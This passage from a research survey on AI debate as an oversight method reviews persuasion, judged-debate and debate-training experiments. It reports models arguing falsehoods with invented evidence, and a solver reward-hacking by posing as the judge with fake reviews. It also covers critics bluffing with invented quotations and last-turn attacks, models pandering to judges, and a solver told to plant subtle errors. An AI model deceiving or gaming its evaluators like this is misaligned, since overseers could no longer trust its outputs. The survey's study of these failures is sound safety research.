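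Single crossing therefore seems to fail here because true and false claims are about equally costly to defend, and Spence's model predicts pooling when costs are equal. The experiment does not show that false claims are less costly. The truth may even have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, since 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Part of that gap may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, and from there a 40-point fall ends at 15, while a 40-point rise ends near the top, at 95.

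Results with newer models varied. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people 23.2 points towards the theories and 17.1 points away from them, while Gemini 3 Pro moved them 16.1 points towards and 25.3 away. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whichever side the researchers assigned it. Claude's result comes closest in the study to showing that falsehoods are easier to argue persuasively than the truth, but the confidence intervals for its two figures overlap.

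The freedom to invent evidence made falsehoods much easier to argue for. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the substantive claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those against. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. Part of the fall came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true statements that suggested a false conclusion.

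An honest opponent could partly replace that instruction by exposing invented evidence. It would also have to supply the missing context when a true statement is misleading, which may take more explaining than pointing out a lie.

Costello and colleagues also tested a form of reply. After the first experiment, they told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with newer models, corrections after the debunking conversations did not reduce the effect of debunking. The replies therefore weakened the case for false conclusions but not for true ones, as debate requires. But the researchers had revealed who was lying, and no opponent tried to discredit a true conclusion with invented objections. In terms of the three-rate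 model, the experiment tests whether people accept a correct refutation but does not measure false alarms.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, show what happens as an unopposed persuader improves. They paid quiz takers for right answers to two-choice questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers gave the answer the human persuader wanted 85.1% of the time when it was right and 35.4% of the time when it was wrong. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader, the figures were 88.6% and 45.7%.

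Both human persuaders and Claude succeeded much more often when arguing for right answers, but this partly reflects what the quiz takers already knew. The change from human persuaders to Claude is better evidence of how hard each kind of answer is to defend. Replacing people with Claude raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.5%, so the skill slope was negative when no opponent replied. However, right answers had less room to improve. The odds of success, which partly allow for this, rose by a factor of 1.36 for right answers and 1.54 for wrong ones. This suggests that additional persuasive skill favours falsehood, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

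### When the liar has the advantage

Some experiments add an opponent but put it at a disadvantage. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a language model explain the right answer to a question, another defend a plausible wrong answer, and a third choose between them. One question was whether sharks can get cancer, which they can. All five models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, could mislead a judge that was a copy of the same model, and the judge was often confident in its wrong choice.

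The two sides were equally strong but had very different instructions. The copy with the right answer had to stay neutral and avoid persuasive techniques, while its opponent had to be forceful and emotional and never admit doubt. Each wrote once, under the same word limit, and neither could reply, so the find rate was zero by design. The experiment shows that a falsehood can persuade a model, but it can't show that falsehoods take less effort to make persuasive than truths, because no copy argued for the true answers with the same force. Extra length also didn't consistently help the copy defending the false answer. For most of the models, confident mistakes were least common when each side had 90 to 120 words.

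In a small, preliminary hackathon experiment, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes used a much stronger model for the potential liar than for its opponent. The debates caught fewer hidden vulnerabilities in code than a weak model did by inspecting the code alone.

A contest in which only the liar is stronger cannot show whether single crossing holds, however lopsided the result. Suppose the stronger debater wins 60% of the time when it defends a falsehood. If it would win 90% of the time when defending the truth, its extra strength helps more when it defends the truth. If it would still win only 60% of the time, whether its claim is true makes no difference to the verdict. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the same pair of models with each defending the truth in turn. Averaged over both arrangements, the judge would be right 65% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Even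 in the first case, the judge would be right only 40% of the time when the liar is stronger, so developers would still have good reason to match the debaters in strength.

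## Judged debates: does the true side gain more from skill?

Few experimenters have run the skill-slope test, which checks whether judges become more accurate as both debaters become more skilful. Most have tested whether judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy. Early experimenters usually gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read.

### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions about long passages they had not read in full. Seeing one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer did not make them more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments. Short excerpts from the passage did help. Neither experiment included a consultancy.

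In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters had the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts they quoted. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well.

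Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions from the same collection, again with the story hidden from the judge. After a debate, weaker models judged correctly 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any arguments.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge, a weaker model, could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped reliably only on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, and the results on the other tasks were mixed.

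### Why a hidden text flatters debate

In these experiments, the software marked each genuine quotation so that the judge knew it came word for word from the story. A verified quotation is hard evidence, like the certificate that a seller can hide but not forge. A debater defending a false answer can still quote selectively or misread a sentence, but cannot get an invented sentence marked as genuine.

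Verified quotes from the story improve all three rates in the debate model. The critic can search the whole story for a sentence that contradicts the claim, so the find rate is high. The judge can read that sentence and knows it is real, which raises the uphold rate. A critic attacking a true answer will usually have trouble finding a sentence that seems to refute it, so the false-alarm rate is low. Debaters arguing about whether a research plan will work have no such text to quote.

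The comparison with consultancy removes part of this advantage, because consultants could also quote from the story, and Michael and colleagues gave them twice the space per turn. But a consultant defending a wrong answer leaves out the sentence that would disprove it. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of judges' mistakes in human consultancies to consultants withholding the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent shows the judge that evidence. Debate's ten-point advantage may therefore come mostly from having someone look up what the other side omitted.

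Consultancy is also a harsh baseline. The experimenters make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary AI system might answer most of the same questions correctly. Michael and colleagues chose this setup to represent a worst case of training on human approval. It fairly represents what happens when a system tries to deceive its evaluator, but it exaggerates how much worse a judge would do in everyday use without an opposing debater.

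Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, which may seem to contradict the experience of the researchers who had debated physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020. Their setting gave such arguments little room. The honest debater could reread the entire story in well under an hour, and the flaw in a false argument was usually a misread or missing passage. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, and a whole session averaged about 1,000 words. A debater can't bury an error among thousands of unwritten steps when the dispute is about why a character left a spaceship. (The consultants who "obfuscated" evidence were withholding it, which is a different and much simpler tactic.)

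### More skill, with the text still hidden

Khan and colleagues came closest to the skill-slope test. They made the debaters on both sides more persuasive in the same way, without training them, for instance by having a model write several versions of a speech and picking the one another model found most convincing. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so the correct side won more often. Additional skill therefore helped the true side more on these questions. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the improvement was smaller.

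Michael and colleagues compared two levels of skill by treating GPT-4 as the weaker debater and students as the stronger one. Replacing GPT-4 with students raised judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. We would expect this pattern if an opponent restores single crossing, because skill would then help the honest side more in debates, while a consultant with no opponent could still use it to hide evidence. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 and the students differed in many ways besides skill, and the researchers added the consultancies and the AI debaters partway through the project.

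Their analysis of mistakes also supports this. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A better debater would have found some of these, so the find rate had room to rise. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the judge's latest reasoning.

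The study also offers a little direct evidence that defending a false answer takes more work when people argue about a text. The researchers hid each speech from the judge until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have given the answer away. They report this as a design decision and give no times. But nobody seems to have measured how much effort each further point of survival takes, which is what single crossing concerns.

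### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the hidden text. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competitive-programming problem or answered a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the proposer's answer. A weaker model that could see the full problem then judged the answer.

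The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings tested and made no measurable difference in the other two. The published error rates can also be used to estimate how often answers survived.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critic objects to wrong answers | Critic objects to right answers | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy to debate | Right answers accepted, consultancy to debate |
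|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73% | 5% | 61% to 33% | 95% to 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 49% to 22% | 99% to 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 70% to 47% | 96% to 99% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 47% | 4% | 42% to 42% | 93% to 95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 63% | 16% | 38% to 43% | 84% to 88% |

These percentages are approximate because they assume the proposer was right equally often in both formats. In the first three pairings, the gap between the survival rates of right and wrong answers widened by 26 to 28 points, almost entirely because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. In the last two pairings, the gap barely changed.

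The critic's rate of objecting to wrong answers is close to the find rate, although a critic can object for a mistaken reason. The objection rate alone doesn't predict where debate will help. The Opus and gpt-oss critics each objected to about half of the wrong answers, but only the Opus judge benefited. After a consultancy, the Opus judge accepted 70% of wrong answers and the gpt-oss judge accepted 42%, so the Opus judge had more errors for a critic of that quality to correct.

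Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge would be from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of weighing them as testimony. To measure the second condition, which concerns the uphold rate, they had another model read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in at least 88% of verdicts after a consultancy or debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, as if having a critic made checking unnecessary. No person has verified these ratings.

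In one debate, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The critic had found the flaw, so the error was the judge's. In a debate between the Qwen models, by contrast, the critic questioned the smallest total that a tree-building program should accept. The judge then devised a new test, traced the program through it, and found that the tree had a total of 5 instead of the requested 3.

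There were five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data cannot show which condition matters more. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis that fits their results.

They also varied the strength of one judge. When a judge as large as the critic replaced the smaller Qwen judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3, because the score after consultancies rose while the score after debates hardly changed. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions had a similar effect, cutting the advantage to 7 points. Combining the larger judge with the simpler instructions left an advantage of 2 points, which could easily be chance. In all three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, and much of their gain came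 from the critic being a better reader. Adding a second consultant did not bring this benefit. When two independent consultants defended their own answers to the programming problems, the judge did no better with the larger models and worse with the smaller ones.

The experiment is a weak test of the false-alarm rate because the critic wasn't rewarded for attacking. It could agree with the proposer, and it was told that both could win if the answer was right. It therefore seldom objected to right answers, except in the weakest pairing. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the critic has to attack even a true answer, and the result depends on how often the judge believes the attack.

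Critics invented few objections, but they did so more often about programs than about puzzles, wrongly objecting in about 1% to 2% of all puzzle debates and in 3% to 11% of programming debates. Lying about code is easier because a made-up account of what a program does can seem right to a judge who cannot run it, while a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several example grids that the judge can see. Having an opponent does not remove this difference. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that changed a counter. The proposer pointed out the omission, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

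Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening opinion gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, one independent critique seems to be enough, and it takes less compute than a full debate. But the theory of debate relies on a long exchange to narrow a large dispute to a point that the judge can check, and these tasks don't need that. Even a long program can be shown to be wrong with a single input on which it fails. Arguments that can be refuted in one step are also poorly suited to studying obfuscation.

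An earlier experiment by the same group shows how much such results depend on the answer key. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the programs that the benchmark labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The group traced this to the benchmark and found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for every date from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine dates. Both debaters returned ten and the judge agreed, so the verdict counted as a mistake.

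### People with no text to check

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on factual questions without verified evidence. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The experimenters told participants not to look anything up.

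Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group started ten points lower, so part of its gain may have come from having more errors to correct.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate, then discussed it with other people or with AI systems. Pooling their pre-discussion answers with the main group's gives a sample of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That gain is smaller than the headline figure but comes from more people.

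| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate (324 people) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| After a consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate misled far fewer of the people who were already right than consultancy did, but it did not correct more of those who were mistaken. In the experiments on persuading people of conspiracy theories, a later rebuttal more than undid the damage. In debate, the opponent seems to have prevented much of the damage by making the false case less convincing to people who held the true belief.

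The 16% is the closest these studies come to a false-alarm rate for human judges, since it counts people who abandoned a true belief after hearing a capable model attack it. The 35% combines the find and uphold rates, because the transcripts don't show whether an unconvinced reader got a poor refutation or didn't accept a good one. The separation is modest by either measure. An accuracy of 59% corresponds to a gap of about 17 points between the survival rates of true and false answers, compared with 68 points in Michael and colleagues' debates, where the judge could trust the quotations.

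Lying may have been harder because each debater had to keep its case consistent with a broader position, which for the false side was sometimes a large falsehood. The debater denying that there was a market for supersonic flights, for example, also had to maintain that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could mention Concorde. Irving and colleagues had found in their digit experiment that forcing the liar to commit to one answer made the truth much easier to defend. The consultants followed the same rule, so it cannot explain why debate and consultancy differed, but an opponent can readily exploit such a commitment. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

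Combining several judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into 72 groups of three after the fact and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### Model judges reading the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge these debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude Sonnet 4 also did no better after debate than after consultancy. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

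The debaters and their prompts were the same for every judge, so the critic's chance of finding a flaw was also the same. The differences between judges must therefore come mainly from their uphold and false-alarm rates and from what they already knew. The three-rate model predicts an accuracy near 50% for a judge that accepts invented objections as often as real ones. Gemma knew most of the answers before reading the debates but did no better than chance after reading them.

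Most of the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates. The researchers tried to get around this by instructing the models to hold a general belief about each topic, which was accurate in half of the runs and mistaken in the other half. Across all runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. In the runs with a mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its mistaken belief may only have been following the first instruction.

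This study and Kenton and colleagues' study both found signs that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge nearly as strong as the debaters can work out the answer alone, and a much weaker one cannot tell a good objection from a bad one. Human judges complicate this pattern because they probably knew less about these topics than any of the models but still benefited from debate. They may have been better at evaluating arguments than their low initial accuracy suggests.

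Neither this study nor the one by Elasky and colleagues made the debaters more skilful while keeping the judge and the questions the same. The positive slopes all come from the studies by Khan, Kenton and Michael and their respective colleagues, and the steepest come from tasks with a hidden text. It is still unknown whether extra skill would favour the true side as clearly when debaters can invent their evidence.

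### What the debater believes

These experiments count any answer that the answer key marks wrong as a lie. But a model might believe a wrong answer, in which case defending it would take no more effort than defending a right one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of belief separately by using questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, kept the 145 questions on which all four were consistent, and had the models argue both sides before a weaker model.

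All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. This fits the idea that insincere argument is harder, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of the verdicts on a given question, whoever argued for it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, which is likely among models trained on similar data, then the position they believed was also the one it already favoured. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare how well debaters who disagree on a question each defend the same position.

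When another model compared individual arguments without being told which side their author believed, it rated those against the author's own belief as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that insincere arguments are worse. An evaluator who approved the better-written argument would tend to approve the one its author did not believe, whereas the judge of the whole debate more often chose the side the debater believed. The two evaluators were different models, so some of the contrast may be due to their preferences.

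The study's questions had no true or false answers, so it cannot provide a find, uphold or false-alarm rate. But it found a bias that would distort the last two. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Nobody answers the second speaker's last objection, so a judge with this bias would accept more of that speaker's objections, whether real or invented. Later experiments, including the one with human judges, avoided the problem by having both sides write at the same time.

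Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge whose opinions conflicted with the models' own, then let them choose a side. The models often abandoned their own position for the judge's. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did this more when they would face no opponent, as expected if an opponent makes pandering riskier, but the two OpenAI models did it more when they would face one. The prospect of a rebuttal was therefore not enough to prevent pandering, at least in models not trained to debate.

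Another difficulty is that the debaters in most proposals are copies of one model, so they share its mistaken beliefs. If the model wrongly treats a claim as true, the copy defending it argues sincerely and the copy attacking it has no information about where the error is. The find rate for that claim could be close to zero even if the argument is short and anyone with the right knowledge could refute it.

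## Training experiments: what happens when debaters are optimized to win

Training strains the skill-slope test much more than the judged debates did, because it makes both debaters far better at winning than prompting a model or picking the best of several speeches does.

### Early tests with optimized debaters

The debaters in Irving and colleagues' 2018 image game chose their moves by search instead of being trained to play. Before each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond, so both sides played close to the best possible game against that judge. The judge had been trained beforehand on random pixels and stayed the same throughout. Training it together with the debaters would have required the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle.

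Moving last was a large advantage. In the version with four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit to one false digit, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it revealed the last pixel and 51.0% when the liar did. The judge was right 48.2% of the time when given four random pixels. All the players were near-perfect, so the results can't show whether the honest player's advantage grew or shrank as both sides improved.

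Arnesen, Rein and Michael measured a slope in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates. Then it debated copies of itself, writing two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. For the judge, the researchers trained GPT-4 Turbo to imitate human verdicts, because the unmodified model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

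Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained the same way persuaded the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Extra skill therefore helped the true side when there was an opponent, as Khan and colleagues had found by selecting persuasive speeches. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not improved verdicts.

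After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. Supporting quotations are probably easier to find for a right answer than for a wrong one. If so, debate training made the model rely more on a signal that favours the truth, while consultancy training made it rely less on one. The debater's methods also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so much of what the consultants learned was specific to one judge's weaknesses.

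Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading independently written speeches for both answers. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, did as well as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that judges benefited mainly from comparing the evidence for the two answers.

### A stronger model and a weaker judge

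In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a much more capable model on a task with no hidden text. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. The same model, given different instructions, then acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that rate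 but soon surpassed it.

The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the answer key, but this was a gain of only 2 percentage points. The result comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

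After the peak, the judge without a critic approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose results stay good is more useful than one whose results peak only briefly.

The unopposed solver learned to write as if it were the judge, or an opponent who had found no mistakes. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver counted only the orders in which letter 9 comes first after lunch, and got 128. It then padded the solution with invented reviews,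 including the remark "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon.

We can apply the skill-slope test using the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This correlation fell steadily during training when the solver had no critic, so extra skill favoured wrong answers. Adding a critic kept it about the same for much longer, which means extra skill favoured neither side much. That is an improvement, but not the rising slope that Arnesen and colleagues found with a hidden text. The correlation may understate the improvement, because a better solver's remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where the judge is more likely to err.

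The two kinds of run also differed in how fast the model learned. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver trained with a critic had therefore been optimized less after the same number of steps, which may explain part of its stability.

### When telling the truth is the cheaper way to win

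In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to deceive the judge by solving each problem correctly in private, then planting a subtle error that changed the final answer. At first it followed these instructions, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in the solution itself. Later in training, it stopped following them and solved the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions.

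The solver ignored the instruction because doing so took less effort and won more often. Following it would have meant doing all the work of an honest solver, then disguising an error well enough to survive inspection. In this experiment, the reward was enough to make the debater honest, even though it had no stake in honesty.

However, solvers facing the judge alone also learned to ignore the instruction, so this result doesn't show that a critic is needed. The judge could check enough of the mathematics to make a tailored falsehood harder to produce than a true answer. Obeying a prompt is also a weak form of dishonesty. A system that had learned a lasting habit of deception in earlier training might not drop it so easily, and Kenton and colleagues leave that test to future work.

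Pretending to be the judge is a different kind of falsehood, because it doesn't require solving the problem. With a weakened judge and no critic, the solver learned to ignore the instruction to deceive over roughly the first fifth of training, then learned to exploit the judge. Telling the truth was easier than constructing a falsehood tailored to the problem, but harder than using a trick that worked on every problem.

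Other results from the study suggest that such tricks transfer easily. Models trained on the judge's approval earned almost as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones, while the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. This difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They explain that mathematical skill is more specific to the problem, whereas a judge tends to make the same errors on every problem, so a model that has discovered a trick can reuse it on problems it has never seen.

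A critic can make the trick difficult again by pointing out what the solution leaves out. Solvers trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they did not make a habit of impersonating the judge.

The reward overrode honest instructions as well as dishonest ones. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against every solution.

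### Critics who exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critics also learned to write much longer critiques, and they won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Writing more takes the same effort whether an objection is real or invented, so this tactic pushes the false-alarm rate up towards the uphold rate.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing critics who went over. All three limits kept training stable. The limit doesn't make an invented objection harder to make than a real one, but it stops critics from using length, the easiest way to make an invented one persuasive. It weakens real objections less, because one mistake is often enough to refute a mathematical answer. In one debate, the solver had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a boundary value could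 be reached. The critic explained in four sentences that it could not, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one.

Objections in other subjects may not fit within the 150-word limit. Kenton and colleagues consider this a drawback, and they think training debaters leads to judge hacking unless some rule restricts the debaters. Even with the limit, critics became more aggressive and used bold type, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

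A parallel training experiment, also on mathematics, allowed each speaker 768 tokens per turn, or very roughly 600 words. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Solvers trained with a critic became more accurate than those trained without one, but the critics learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In a version where the solver could reply before the critic spoke again, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Using a copy of the debaters' model as the judge slowed this trend but did not prevent it. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they illustrate the danger but are less reliable as a measure of its size.

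The researchers blamed two rules. The critic gained only from rejections, and it had the last word, which had also been an advantage in the 2018 image game. They suggested penalizing critics when the solver could show that an objection was spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Those rules can't fully explain why the Google DeepMind critics did less damage, because the main debates in that study had both. The word limit is one difference. Another, which Kenton and colleagues emphasize, is that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so it gains most by learning to attack correct work. The harder problems in the Google DeepMind study gave critics more real errors to report.

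The judge's strength also matters. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics then relied mostly on bluffing, such as inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and writing in capital letters. The judge often believed them.

Letting the solver reply partly made up for this. The solver's rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. With rebuttals, training with the weakened judge produced solvers almost as accurate as those trained with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals brought no improvement with the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues had also found no benefit from rebuttals, in debates where critics weren't rewarded for attacking and seldom invented objections. A reply seems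 to help most when the critic bluffs and the judge can't tell. It also has to come after the bluff, which is why the rebuttal in the Qwen debates didn't protect against a critic that waited until the final turn.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

The Qwen solvers kept improving even as the judge rejected more of their correct work, because their training compared several attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the critic lowers every attempt's score by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change.

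Suppose a critic finds 60% of flaws and invents an objection when it finds none, and the judge accepts 95% of real objections and 90% of invented ones. Correct solutions then survive 10% of the time and wrong ones 7%. This judge rejects too many solutions to be a reliable guide to which ones to trust. But a solver that has to give an answer is still slightly more likely to succeed with a correct one, and over many repetitions that difference can be enough to train it. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse, yet the solver's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

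Debate can therefore work for training a system even when it fails as a way of checking the system's answers. Training requires the gap between the two survival rates to stay positive, although a very small gap is a fragile basis for it. For checking, the gap has to be wide enough that a person learns something from the verdict.

### Finding a flaw and getting the judge to accept it

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the answer key, while keeping the solver fixed. One critic only had to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the second critic also had to defend correct solutions. But the same model evidently learned to recognise errors more easily than to convince the judge of them.

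The find rate can therefore rise while the uphold rate stays low, and the gain is then small. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of real objections and 30% of invented ones. Raising the find rate from 60% to 90% then widens the gap between true and false answers from 12 points to 18. If the judge instead accepts 90% of real objections and 10% of invented ones, the same improvement widens the gap from 48 points to 72. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge was too inconsistent to train the critic well, or that it too rarely changed its initial verdict.

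A judge can also accept the right conclusion for a bad reason. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied debate in 2026 by generating many arguments and selecting among them, published two critiques of an incorrect program. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point of a branching network. The first critique was based on some small cases and wrongly described the program's formula as correct for all of them. It left the judge giving the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to the second critique, the formula gives 6 for a hub with two points attached, when the right answer is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

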